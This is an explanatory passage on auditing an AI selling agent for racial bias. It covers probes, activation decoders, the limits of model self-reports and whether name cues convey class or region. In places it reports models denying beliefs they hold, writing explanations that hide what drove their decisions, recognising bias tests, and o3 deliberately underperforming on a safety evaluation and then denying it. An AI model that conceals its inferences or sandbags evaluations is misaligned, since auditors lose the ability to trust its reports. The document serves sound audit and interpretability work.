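Chen and her co-authors used the same sentence for the probes behind their dashboard's readings. To steer the chatbot, they trained a second set on the user's last message without the sentence, and these probes were nearly as accurate. The activations therefore contained the information without a prompt for it, at least in these conversations. Neplenbroek and her co-authors object that a language model had written the conversations to fit given user attributes and had often conveyed those attributes through stereotypes, which the probes may have picked up.

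In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five models matched pairs of conversations, one with cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration and one without. Each conversation ended with the same request for five movies. They read the activations at the last token of that request and measured how much the cues had changed them. In conversations with cues for a Black user, larger changes in the activations went with larger changes in the recommendations in all five models, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.82 for the change in the movies' plots. These results establish that the activations differed during the real task, but not that the difference represents race. A mention of Kwanzaa changes the activations for many reasons, some of which concern the holiday rather than the user.

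For the laptop audit, the best position to probe is one that occurs in every real negotiation, such as the last token before the price. The auditor can train another probe with the inserted sentence and compare the two. If only the probe with the sentence finds a difference between Lakisha and Emily, the agent may not have inferred race until the sentence prompted it to.

### Whether the probe has learned the attribute or the wording

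In a talk, Viegas (2024), who worked on the dashboard, asked whether a probe captures attributes of users or only of their words. In her example, the probe predicted a wealthy user from the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The prediction is reasonable, but a probe that had only learned to detect expensive brands would make the same one.

This objection also applies to the probes that Neplenbroek and her co-authors trained. The probes reached 100% accuracy in cross-validation, in which each greeting is tested with a probe trained on other greetings. But all the greetings came from a short list of templates and descriptions, such as "a black man" and "a black girl", so a probe that had learned only the word "black" would have passed.

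Besides testing on other kinds of cues, an auditor can keep the same cue but change whom it describes. If a buyer named Emily writes that she wants the laptop for her colleague Lakisha, and the probe returns "Black" for the buyer, it is probably responding to the name wherever it appears. Similarly, if a buyer mentions that her boss owns a Rolls-Royce, and a probe for wealth returns "rich" for the buyer, it is probably responding to any mention of the car.

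A control task tests a related worry, that the probe has memorised a label for each name. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the idea for probes of grammar. The auditor flips a coin for every name, gives all conversations with that name the resulting label, and trains a second probe on these meaningless labels. The difference in accuracy is the probe's selectivity:

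$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{race}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

If the probe scores 97% on race and 95% on the coin flips, its accuracy on race may come from recognising individual names. This comparison makes sense only if the same names appear in training and testing. The probe can't predict coin flips for names it has never seen, so with new names its coin-flip score falls to 50% whatever it has learned.

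Shuffling labels within groups can help test whether a probe is only detecting the group. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transferring an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Transfers from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. An auditor who worries that a probe detects the product rather than race can likewise shuffle the race labels among conversations about the same product.

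A probe with low selectivity isn't necessarily bad, though. For a control task, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gave every distinct word a random part of speech, such as noun or verb. Its probing method still got 74% right, about 20 points less than with the real labels. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that activations can carry the information needed for a random task. For example, if a model's activations identify each name precisely, a probe can learn any label for it.

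### Forced classes and calibration

A probe can return only the classes it was trained on. If the auditor trained it on four races, it will assign one of them to every buyer, including a buyer that is another AI agent. A "no information" class helps, but not reliably. Neplenbroek et al. tested probes on conversations that gave no clue to the user's age. At the end of these conversations, the probes for Gemma returned "child" 100% of the time, and those for Llama 90%. This may again be because the probes were trained on bare greetings, which the conversations no longer resembled by then.

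Their surprisal measure lacked a "no information" class. For Llama, "low" socioeconomic status had the lowest surprisal in every neutral conversation, while the probe never returned it. An auditor should therefore train the probe's "no information" class on conversations as long and varied as those in the audit. The auditor should also compare the probe's output between names instead of interpreting it for one name, because a default that is the same for Lakisha and Emily cancels out when the outputs are subtracted.

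The auditor also needs to check that the probe is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. Among conversations for which it gives "Black" a probability of 0.8, about 80% should carry that label. The auditor can group held-out labelled conversations by predicted probability, compare the average prediction in each group with the share that carry the label, and rescale the probe's output if the two differ.

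When a linear probe separates the training groups perfectly, larger weights always improve the fit, so its uncalibrated probabilities approach 0 and 1 unless the auditor penalises large weights. Calibration can also fail when the mix of cases changes. A probe trained on equal numbers of Black and white users will tend to overstate the probability that a user is Black in a setting where only one user in ten is.

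A calibrated probe reading of 0.8 means that 80% of the labelled conversations with similar readings came from Black users, not that the agent is 80% sure that Lakisha is Black. A user can easily mistake the percentages on Chen and her co-authors' dashboard for the chatbot's own degree of certainty.

### Information that the model may not use

A model can encode information that has little effect on its output. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users and Know It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that strongly encoded the user's age but tended to report "child" when asked. Steering the activations toward the correct age group made its reports more accurate, so the model could use the information when steering amplified it.

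If race is readable from the agent's activations but can't influence its output, it doesn't count as a perceived attribute, so probe accuracy alone doesn't show that the probe measures perception. Correlations like those of Yan and colleagues add some support, since the internal difference was larger where the recommendations changed more. Removing the relevant direction from the activations and checking whether the decision changes gives stronger evidence. A probe is useful even before that test. If a well-validated probe finds no difference between the names at any layer or position, perceived race becomes a less likely explanation of the disparity, though a linear probe can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly.

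### Decoders that answer in words

A probe needs a list of classes in advance, but newer tools called decoders or verbalisers do not. A decoder is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained general-purpose decoders on varied tasks. One decoder identified a secret word that another model had been trained to hint at but never say.

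*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes decoders built specifically for a model's beliefs about users. The paper comes from Transluce, a research organisation that studies the inner workings of AI models. The researchers did not know what the model had perceived, so to label each conversation they continued it with a question whose answer depends on the attribute and took the model's reply as its "revealed belief". If a model tells a user to renew a driver's licence at an office in Tokyo, it has evidently assumed that the user lives in Japan.

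On real conversations, the decoder for Llama 3.1 8B matched the users' own gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the revealed belief 73% of the time, better than a linear probe trained on the users' true gender. Such a probe learns to predict the users' actual gender, which can differ from what the model believes. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the decoder matched true gender 47% of the time, compared with 26% for an open question and 6% for multiple choice. Direct questions may become less reliable as models grow, though two models are weak evidence for a trend.

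Revealed beliefs were hard to obtain from these conversations. A request for a story about the user almost always produced a story about a woman. Choi and her co-authors found two requests that worked for gender in the 8B model, and kept only the conversations in which both gave the same result. They found none without heavy bias for the 70B model or for other attributes. An auditor who wants to validate a decoder for race would first have to find requests that reveal the model's belief about race without such bias.

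Decoders also use their own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked questions such as which currency a country uses. One kind of decoder got 64% right from Llama's activations, and an ordinary copy of Llama got 64% right from the text alone. For another model, Ministral, the text-only copy did better, at 68% against 61%. Li and colleagues also showed that activations often contain enough information to reconstruct much of the input text. When a decoder had knowledge that the model it was reading lacked, it made up answers from that knowledge.

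In the laptop audit, a decoder could recover the name Lakisha from the agent's activations and then answer "Black" because of its own associations with the name. Separating these two steps doesn't solve the problem. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) first turns an activation into text, without access to the question, and then has another model answer from the text. This is meant to reduce invented content, but if the text contains only the name, any race in the answer is the second model's inference. The system in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) first compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and the decoder receives only this list. An auditor could check whether the list contains race or just the name, although the decoder might still be able to guess race from a concept for the name.

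A text-only comparison should therefore accompany any decoder result. For a stricter test, the auditor can train a copy of the agent to associate an invented surname with wealthy buyers, without teaching the decoder anything about the name. If the decoder then identifies a wealthy buyer from the copy's activations but not from the original agent's, the answer can't have come from the decoder's own knowledge of the name.

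## Why a model's report can misstate what it perceived

An auditor asks the selling agent about Lakisha's race to learn what the agent perceived when it set her discount, but the answer can be wrong. The agent never had to name a race while haggling, and it answers in a copy of the negotiation, after a question that the original didn't contain. The resulting errors can make the manipulation check fail when the agent did perceive her race, or pass when it didn't.

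*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) lists conditions that a model's description of its own internal state should meet. The two that matter most for an audit are that the description is accurate and that it is grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state changed. An accurate description can still be ungrounded. In Lindsey's example, a model correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned to do so in training, without inspecting its internal state. Similarly, the agent may answer "Black" for every Lakisha because the name is common among Black Americans, and it would give the same answer if race had played no part in the negotiation.

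### Withheld answers and default answers

Training often discourages chat models from guessing people's race, which is probably why the tuned models in the Trust Game study refused to guess while their base versions answered. If the selling agent perceives Lakisha as Black but answers "unknown", the check understates the effect of her name on perceived race, and the auditor may reject a correct explanation.

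It is hard to measure how often an ordinary model misreports what it perceived, because nobody knows what it perceived. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by building models with a known belief. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 examples in which users asked about health, lifestyle and other subjects where gender matters, and the answers always suited a woman (or, for a second model, a man). The training text never stated the user's gender, and further examples trained the models to deny knowing it.

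Cywiński and his co-authors then asked two-choice questions whose correct answer depended on the user's gender. The fine-tuned models did about as well as the original Gemma when its prompt stated the gender, so they had evidently learned the belief and could act on it. But when the researchers asked the version that assumed a female user, "Just between us, what's my gender?", it replied that it had no information about that. An auditor who trusted this reply would have wrongly ruled out the model's belief about the user's gender as the explanation for its advice.

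Prefilling usually exposed the belief. The researchers wrote the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Having the model write the user's next message also worked. With either method, a smaller model playing the auditor guessed the gender correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the laptop audit, the auditor could start the agent's answer with "The buyer's race is", if the vendor's service allows it. If the agent then writes "Black" for Lakisha and "white" for Emily, its earlier refusals aren't evidence that it failed to infer the buyer's race.

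Reading the activations helped less when the question was direct, because the model could refuse without using the gender, and the information was often missing from the activations during the refusal. An auditor should therefore probe activations from the negotiation rather than from the agent's answer to the race question. Karvonen and colleagues found that their decoder beat earlier activation-reading methods on these gender models. In *Retrieval is Enough*, a 2026 comparison on the same task, the decoder did best on direct questions, but a method that looks up similar stored activations did best on ordinary ones.

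These models learned the user's gender in training, whereas the selling agent would have to infer race from a name. Their denials also came from a single round of fine-tuning, and Cywiński and his co-authors warn that secrets that arise more naturally may be harder to find. The 90% figure therefore shows that prefilling can work, but it doesn't measure how often a commercial agent withholds a race it has inferred.

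A model can also give a default answer that doesn't reflect what it perceived. Tonneau and colleagues asked three models to classify users as Black, white or unknown. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 answered "Black" in more than 99% of cases, but OLMo 2 did so in only 65.1%. When the prompt didn't state the user's race, OLMo 2 nearly always answered "white", and it never answered "Black" for users who wrote in African American English. Yet dialect changed OLMo 2's advice more than it changed the advice of the other two models. Tonneau and colleagues take this as a sign that wording can change a model's behaviour without any measurable inference about race.

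OLMo 2 may have inferred nothing, but its reports are weak evidence of that, because they also missed a third of the cases in which the prompt gave the answer. An auditor should include a condition that states the buyer's race outright, to measure how often the model reports it correctly.

### Inferences that begin with the question

Prefilling makes the agent less likely to withhold an answer, but like a forced choice, it can make the agent name a race it hadn't already inferred. An ordinary question can do the same. The agent might have used "Lakisha" only to greet the buyer, and connected the name with race only when the auditor asked. The check would then pass even though the agent hadn't inferred a race when it set the discount.

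An auditor with access to the model's activations can test whether the question itself changes a probe's readings by comparing them with and without the question, as with the sentence that Neplenbroek and her co-authors inserted.

An auditor who sees only the agent's text output can ask placebo questions about things the agent had no reason to infer, such as whether Lakisha is left-handed. If the agent has to choose and picks the same answer in nearly every run, then a consistent answer about race isn't evidence that it had inferred race earlier. But answering "unknown" about handedness doesn't show that the agent had inferred race earlier either. A name carries some information about race and almost none about handedness, so the agent may have inferred Lakisha's race only when asked.

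Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used placebo questions while testing whether models could detect changes to their own activations. When its activations were altered at one layer, a Qwen model reported a feeling of having hands in 29% of runs. It also answered yes in 16.3% of coherent runs when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the model detected something, because it answered yes to the real question more often than to either of these, but they would have overestimated how much it detected without the placebo questions.

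### Answers that any reader could give

The agent may also answer the race question from general knowledge of American names, and report what most people would assume about Lakisha. That answer overstates what the agent perceived if it ignored the name while haggling. It can also hide any unusual associations the agent has with a name.

One test for this is whether another model can answer just as well from the same text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applied the test to a model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Models wrote a sentence and then judged their own temperature, while other models guessed it from the same prompt and sentence. According to the summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual"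 sentence, whatever the actual setting. An outside model could guess the temperature equally well, so the reports evidently depended on the text, which was available to both.

A similar result holds for grammar. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' answers about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. According to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than other models' answers did. Such comparisons have to account for similarity between models, which *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes largely explained the apparent advantage of asking a model about itself.

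Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found the same weakness in a more direct test. An earlier experiment had used a model's activations to divide short descriptions of good and bad behaviour into two classes. After seeing labelled examples in its prompt, the model could predict the class of new descriptions, which seemed to show knowledge of its own activations. But for one way of forming the classes, a simple classifier given only the input text's initial encoding did at least as well. For another, Singh et al. built classes that no longer matched the meaning of the descriptions, and the model then did little better than always guessing the more common class.

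Agreement among models doesn't validate a model's report of what it perceived. The four models and ten human raters that Morla and her co-authors asked about names all identified the intended race, but they could all do so from the name alone. Suppose one selling agent perceives race and lowers the discount because of it, while another ignores the name until the auditor asks. Both agents and every human rater answer "Black" for Lakisha. Adding more raters wouldn't help distinguish the agents, because raters can't observe either agent's activations. Their agreement is useful for showing that the name is a clear cue.

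A report based on general knowledge can still be accurate, because a name that makes most readers think of race may have had the same effect on the agent. But the auditor can't rely on the report when the agent's perception differs from what most readers would assume, and those are the cases where another model's answer can't replace the agent's own.

### Changing the state and asking again

Researchers can test whether a report is grounded in the model's internal state by changing the model's activations, keeping the text the same, and seeing whether the report changes. Lindsey did this with several Claude models, all now superseded. He recorded the activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them while the model processed an unrelated prompt. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one.

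Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of these models, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. In Lindsey's example, the model reported an injected thought before the concept had appeared in its text, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from what it had written. His results are evidence that grounded reports are possible, but he stresses that "failures of introspection remain the norm."

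Singh and his co-authors asked whether models detect an injection into their activations or only that something is unusual. They added a condition that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported this as an injected thought. Both models still failed to tell the two conditions apart when the researchers added an answer option for manipulation through text.

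Lederman and Mahowald found that models were worse at naming an injected concept than at detecting an injection. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the layers where each rate peaked, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9% of coherent runs but named the right concept in only 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection in any of the 80 runs without one. When Qwen named a wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time.

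The second number matters more for an audit, because the auditor needs to know which race the agent perceived rather than whether something about the buyer was unusual. The "apple" answers also show that a wrong report can be very consistent. If the agent answers "white" for most buyers, the auditor should check what it answers when the prompt contains no name.

Lederman and Mahowald also examined the models' internal layers on runs where the models denied detecting anything. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed the difference. So a model may have registered an injection even when it denies detecting one.

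An auditor with access to the weights can adapt Lindsey's method by keeping Lakisha's name in the prompt, shifting the agent's activations toward those for a white buyer and asking about race again. If the answer remains "Black" even though the shift changes the discount, the report is probably based on the name in the prompt. If the answer becomes "white", the shift may only have made that word more likely. Lindsey gives a similar example of a researcher who stimulates whatever makes a model say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The auditor would do better to ask a question that "white" doesn't answer, such as whether this buyer is the same race as the previous one.

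### Explanations written after the decision

Asking the agent why it offered Lakisha a 6% discount is riskier than asking about her race, because the agent can write an explanation to fit the price. It might give a plausible reason, such as her opening offer or the laptop's condition, even if Emily made the same offer for the same laptop and got 9%. Such explanations usually make race look less important than it was.

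In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. On new questions, the models tended to choose the first option too, but their written reasoning gave other grounds. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a similar result for newer reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. When researchers planted hints in the prompt, these models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

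If the agent's reasoning never mentions race, an auditor therefore can't conclude that race had no effect. A trace that mentions race is better evidence, at least that the agent inferred it. The agent wrote the trace before the price and without a question from the auditor, so neither could have prompted the inference.

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) studied explanations of this kind from seven models in *Stereotype or Personalization?*. They generated 120,000 requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations. Some users stated their race, some revealed it indirectly through dialect or things they mentioned, and some gave no indication. The researchers then asked each model, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" To check the answers, they looked up the share of students or residents in each recommended place who were of the user's race.

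The table shows the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users.

| Model | Model answered yes | Model answered no | No sign of race in the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 37.8 | 15.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 15.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.4 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.2 | 11.7 | 7.2 |
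| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5 | 12.4 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8 | 17.8 | 11.3 |

Kantharuban and her co-authors found that even when a model denied that race had played a role, it recommended neighbourhoods with more Black residents to Black users than to users who gave no sign of their race. Every model showed significant differences of this kind for users who weren't white, though not on every task. For example, the universities that GPT-4o Mini recommended averaged 11.18% Black students for Black users after a denial and 11.17% for users who gave no sign of their race.

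The answers had some value, since the recommendations differed far more when a model answered yes. But models almost always answered yes when a non-white user had stated their race, and at most 7.7% of the time when the user had only hinted at it. A model could produce this pattern by checking whether the request mentioned race, without knowing how it had chosen the neighbourhoods.

Some denials may have been true. If a user mentions volunteering for an organisation that serves mainly Black communities, a model may recommend neighbourhoods associated with the organisation without inferring anything about the user's race. The cue would then change the recommendations, but not through perceived race. The experiment shows that a denial doesn't rule out an effect of the cue, but not that the models concealed what they had perceived.

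Lindsey tested how models explain an output they didn't choose by inserting the word "bread" into a Claude model's answer where it made no sense. The model later called the word an accident. When he also added activations for "bread" earlier in the conversation, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model's explanation depended partly on its earlier activations and not only on the text. But the second explanation was still false, since Lindsey had inserted the word.

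A simpler version doesn't require access to the activations. An auditor can change the agent's offer from 6% to 12% in a copy of the transcript, then ask the agent why it offered that discount. If the agent justifies 12% as readily as it justified 6%, its explanations are a poor guide to what determined either discount.

### When the model recognises the test

A question about a buyer's race is unusual in a laptop negotiation and may make the agent treat the conversation as a bias test. The agent might then answer "unknown" even if it perceived Lakisha as Black. If the question appears only in a copy of the conversation, it doesn't affect the original discount, so the auditor finds a disparity but little sign that the agent perceived race. If the negotiation itself looks like a test, the agent may also offer more equal discounts, and the results will then understate both the disparity and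 the agent's perception of race.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that models can identify such tests when asked. But their 89% figure is based on the models' reports, and some models may have worked out the test's purpose only because they were asked. The figure also doesn't show that recognising the test changed any decision. Reports may also be false. Cywiński and his co-authors cite a finding from another field that OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it.

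To find out whether the race question reveals the audit, the auditor can make two more copies of the negotiation, add the race question to one, and then ask in both what the conversation is for. If, for example, 70% of answers mention a bias test after the race question and 5% do without it, the question is probably the cause. The auditor should then try a less conspicuous one, perhaps as part of a customer record that also asks for the buyer's age group and intended use of the laptop, although the agent's answers to the other questions can influence its answer about race. If both percentages are high, the negotiation itself reveals the audit, and the auditor needs a more realistic one, such as a real sales conversation with the name changed.

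### When reports are still useful

Reports remain the main evidence available for a closed model, and they are easy to collect. They can also predict behaviour. Tonneau and his co-authors compared three models' answers about users' race with the advice the models gave on health, salaries and legal problems. The race a model reported significantly predicted its advice in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, after the researchers controlled for the race they had tried to signal, the reading level and the underlying request. In those seven, the reported race also had a larger effect than the signalled race.

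GPT-5.2's recommended salaries differed by $1,239 between users it reported as Black and users it reported as white. The corresponding difference by signalled race was $238, which wasn't significant. But the model's reports didn't predict its health or legal advice. A prompt's wording might also influence both the report and the advice, so the correlation doesn't establish that the reported perception caused the salary difference. Tonneau and his co-authors warn that a model's stated inference may reflect how the researcher framed the task.

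Two experiments with fine-tuned models make a stronger case for self-knowledge. Singh and his co-authors describe one in which researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features in a decision, and the models could then report those weights accurately. The researchers controlled for guessing from the input, but the models may have been recalling stored knowledge instead of observing a decision as they made it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the other, in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour.

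An auditor can use the same idea on a closed model by asking separate copies of the agent what discount they would give Lakisha and Emily, then comparing these predictions with the discounts the agent actually gives. Unlike a report of perceived race, a predicted discount can be checked against a known right answer. If the agent predicts 9% for both buyers but gives Lakisha 6%, the auditor has direct evidence that the agent can't describe its own treatment of her. Even if the agent predicts the gap correctly, it may still be wrong about the cause.

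## Checking for attributes the cue was not meant to convey

Even if the selling agent's reports are accurate and it does perceive Lakisha as Black and Emily as white, the auditor still can't tell why Lakisha gets the smaller discount. Two agents could both answer "Black" when asked about her race but set their discounts differently. Agent A offers 9% and subtracts three percentage points if it perceives the buyer as Black. Agent B ignores race when it sets the price. It starts at 10% and subtracts up to five points, in proportion to the probability it assigns to the buyer having a low income. If it puts that probability at 20% for Emily and 80% for Lakisha, it offers them 9% and 6%, the same as agent A. Both agents therefore pass the manipulation check for race and show the same disparity.

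Audits that check only whether a model infers race from a name can miss the other attributes the name conveys. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, a 2025 résumé audit, every model classified the applicants' names by race as intended. The audit still interprets its results as responses to everything a name conveys, including class, regional origin and how recently a family immigrated.

### Information equivalence

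Political scientists have the same problem with surveys. If people are less willing to attack a country when a survey calls it a democracy, they may be reacting to its form of government, or the word may have made them picture a rich European ally. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, define the condition that rules out the second explanation:

$$B_i(Z_i = 1) = B_i(Z_i = 0) \quad \text{for every } i$$

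Here $Z_i$ is the version of the text that respondent $i$ reads, and $B_i$ is what the respondent believes about everything except the attribute under study. In the laptop audit, $i$ is a run of the negotiation, $Z_i$ is 1 for Lakisha and 0 for Emily, and $B_i$ covers the buyer's income, age, home region and so on. The condition requires these beliefs to be the same whichever name the agent sees. It only needs to hold for beliefs that could affect the discount, so a difference in the buyers' assumed star signs would not matter.

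Randomising the name doesn't guarantee information equivalence. It makes the laptops and opening offers the same on average for both names, but it doesn't control what the agent infers after reading the name. Dafoe et al. expect readers to infer whatever correlates with the stated attribute in the real world. A language model trained on human text will probably do the same.

If information equivalence holds, the auditor can estimate the effect of perceived race by dividing the disparity by the change in perception. In the earlier invented results, the names changed the share of runs in which the agent reported "Black" by 61 percentage points. Dividing the three-point disparity by 0.61 gives 4.9 points, which is the average effect of perceiving the buyer as Black in runs where the name changed that perception. This estimate also assumes that the reports measure perception without error and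 that Lakisha's name never makes the agent less likely to perceive the buyer as Black. If information equivalence fails, the result can be meaningless. The same division gives 4.9 points for agent B, even though its discounts don't depend on race.

### Asking about other attributes

A placebo test checks whether the cue changed beliefs it was not meant to change. Dafoe and colleagues told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and varied whether it was a democracy. They asked about ten other attributes, such as the country's region, religion and trade with the United States. With the basic version of the story, the answers differed significantly on all ten. People who read about a democracy were more likely to picture a country that was richer, mostly Christian and mostly white.

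A placebo test works best with attributes that the cue could plausibly change and that could affect the decision, but that aren't consequences of the intended attribute. For the selling agent, the auditor could ask about income, education, region, migrant status and age, which a name can suggest because names go in and out of fashion. The auditor should ask each question in a separate copy of the negotiation. The auditor should also ask how familiar the name is, because a model may treat an unusual name differently whatever group it suggests.

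Guessing which way such a factor would push the result is risky. In the hiring results that survived statistical correction in *AgentFairBench*, names that suggested a white man received the lowest scores. Morla and colleagues had assumed that white-coded names were the easiest to pronounce, which would have ruled out ease of pronunciation as the explanation. But their ten human raters found the Black-coded names easier on average than the white-coded ones (4.89 against 4.60). When the researchers dropped the hardest name, Geoffrey Schroeder, and the other name with that surname, the pattern kept its direction in three of the four cases, which is weak evidence that pronunciation wasn't the cause.

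Statistical significance is a poor guide to whether a placebo test has passed. With thousands of runs, almost any difference between two names will be significant, and with twenty runs a large one may not be. The auditor should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then test whether the actual difference is smaller. Even then, the test covers only the attributes the auditor listed.

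### What people infer from names

*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) describes five surveys in which 11,530 people in the United States rated 1,000 combinations of first names and surnames. In three of the surveys, respondents guessed the education and income of a person with each name. Their guesses were highest for white and Asian names, lower for Black names and lowest for Hispanic names.

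These three surveys always asked about race first, which might have influenced the later answers. The fourth asked only about class, and 5,631 respondents typed the class they associated with each name. On average, they placed white names between middle and upper class, and Black names between middle and working class. This result was similar to the earlier ones, which suggests that the question about race hadn't created the pattern. Individual names varied widely, though, and respondents placed a few Black names above middle class and a few white names below it.

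*Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?* (Landgrave and Weller, 2021) also asked about migrant status, collecting about 65 ratings for each of twelve men's names. Between 52% and 65% of raters thought a man with one of the Hispanic names was a citizen by birth, compared with 78% to 91% for the white and Black names. Landgrave and Weller had already paired Hispanic surnames with English first names to limit this difference. Changing "Joe" to "Jose" raised the share of raters who thought the person wasn't a citizen by about 19 percentage points.

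Models make similar inferences. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet called Black people lower-class in 12% of its answers and white people in 4%, which fits the status readings Morla and her co-authors collected.

### Whether the other inferences affect decisions

A name can convey class without that affecting the decision, and two studies of American state legislators reached opposite conclusions about whether perceived class affected replies. In October 2018, Landgrave and Weller emailed 4,460 legislators under the twelve names, which they gave to college students who wanted help registering to vote. Legislators replied less often to names that raters had associated with the working class. The fitted model predicts a reply rate 29 percentage points lower for a name that every rater called working-class than for a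 name that no rater did. The predicted gap between Ethan Miller (12% of raters) and Jamal Gaines (45%) is about 10 points. Landgrave and Weller also found the relationship within each racial group, where a difference in perceived race can't easily explain it.

Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names to Signal Race in Experiments*, reanalysed 6,951 emails sent to legislators under 123 names in a 2010 audit. They looked up about 9.3 million registered voters with the same first names, combined their income, education, home value and turnout into one score, and recorded their party separately. Within racial groups, none of 15 correlations between these characteristics and reply rates was significant. On average, a characteristic explained less than 1% of the variation in white legislators' reply rates, whereas the race the name signalled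 explained 10.9%. The racial gap in reply rates remained after controlling for the characteristics.

The studies measured class differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Butler and Homola used voter records to measure the actual circumstances of people with each name, while Landgrave and Weller used other people's impressions of the name. Crabtree and his co-authors note that Americans often misjudge economic reality. If legislators act on their impressions, voter records will measure those impressions poorly, and any real relationship between perceived class and reply rates will look weaker than it is. Landgrave and Weller's measure is also imperfect, because their raters were online workers rather than the legislators, who were unwilling to answer questions about race.

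The number of names matters too. Landgrave and Weller sent thousands of emails, but their measure of class took only twelve values, so some other feature of two or three names could have produced the result. Butler and Homola had ten times as many names but only 51 to 66 emails for each. A reply rate based on 60 emails has a standard error of about six percentage points, which could hide a modest effect of class. The audits also took place eight years apart and used different emails. Asking people what class they associate with Butler and Homola's 123 names, and repeating the analysis with their answers, would show how much of the disagreement comes from how class was measured.

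An auditor of a model can avoid several of these problems, because the model can rate the names itself and the auditor can test hundreds of names thousands of times each. The auditor can then check whether names with the same perceived race but different perceived incomes get different discounts. If they do, perceived income becomes a serious rival explanation, though something else about those names could still be responsible.

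### Region as an example

Perceived region is hard to isolate because most cues for region also suggest class and ethnicity. If a buyer writes "y'all" and "fixing to", the agent may infer that she is from the American South. It may also infer that she has little education, or that she is Black, since speakers of African American English use both expressions too. A postcode identifies the place more precisely, but it can also suggest the neighbourhood's income and ethnic make-up.

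Surnames can also signal both place and class. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used Chilean surnames, drawing on earlier research which found that high-status surnames were concentrated in a few wealthy neighbourhoods of Santiago. Eight models divided 100 probability points among outcomes ordered by status, such as attending a more or less prestigious university. Seven gave significantly more points to high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for common ones, with differences from 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

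Elite surnames also tend to be rare, so the study included ten rare surnames with no particular status. All eight models gave the elite surnames more high-status points than these, so rarity alone doesn't explain the result. But when the models could decline to answer, four of them declined every time. The study didn't ask the models where they thought the people lived. If an auditor used these surnames to signal a wealthy neighbourhood, perceived class could explain any disparity as well as perceived neighbourhood could. The surnames' effect on the models' decisions was close to zero in most cases, so even a strong inference about class may not affect decisions.

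To separate region from class, the auditor can vary both. Here are invented discounts for buyers who give one of four postcodes:

| Region | Higher-income postcode | Lower-income postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 9% | 6% |
| Alabama | 9% | 6% |

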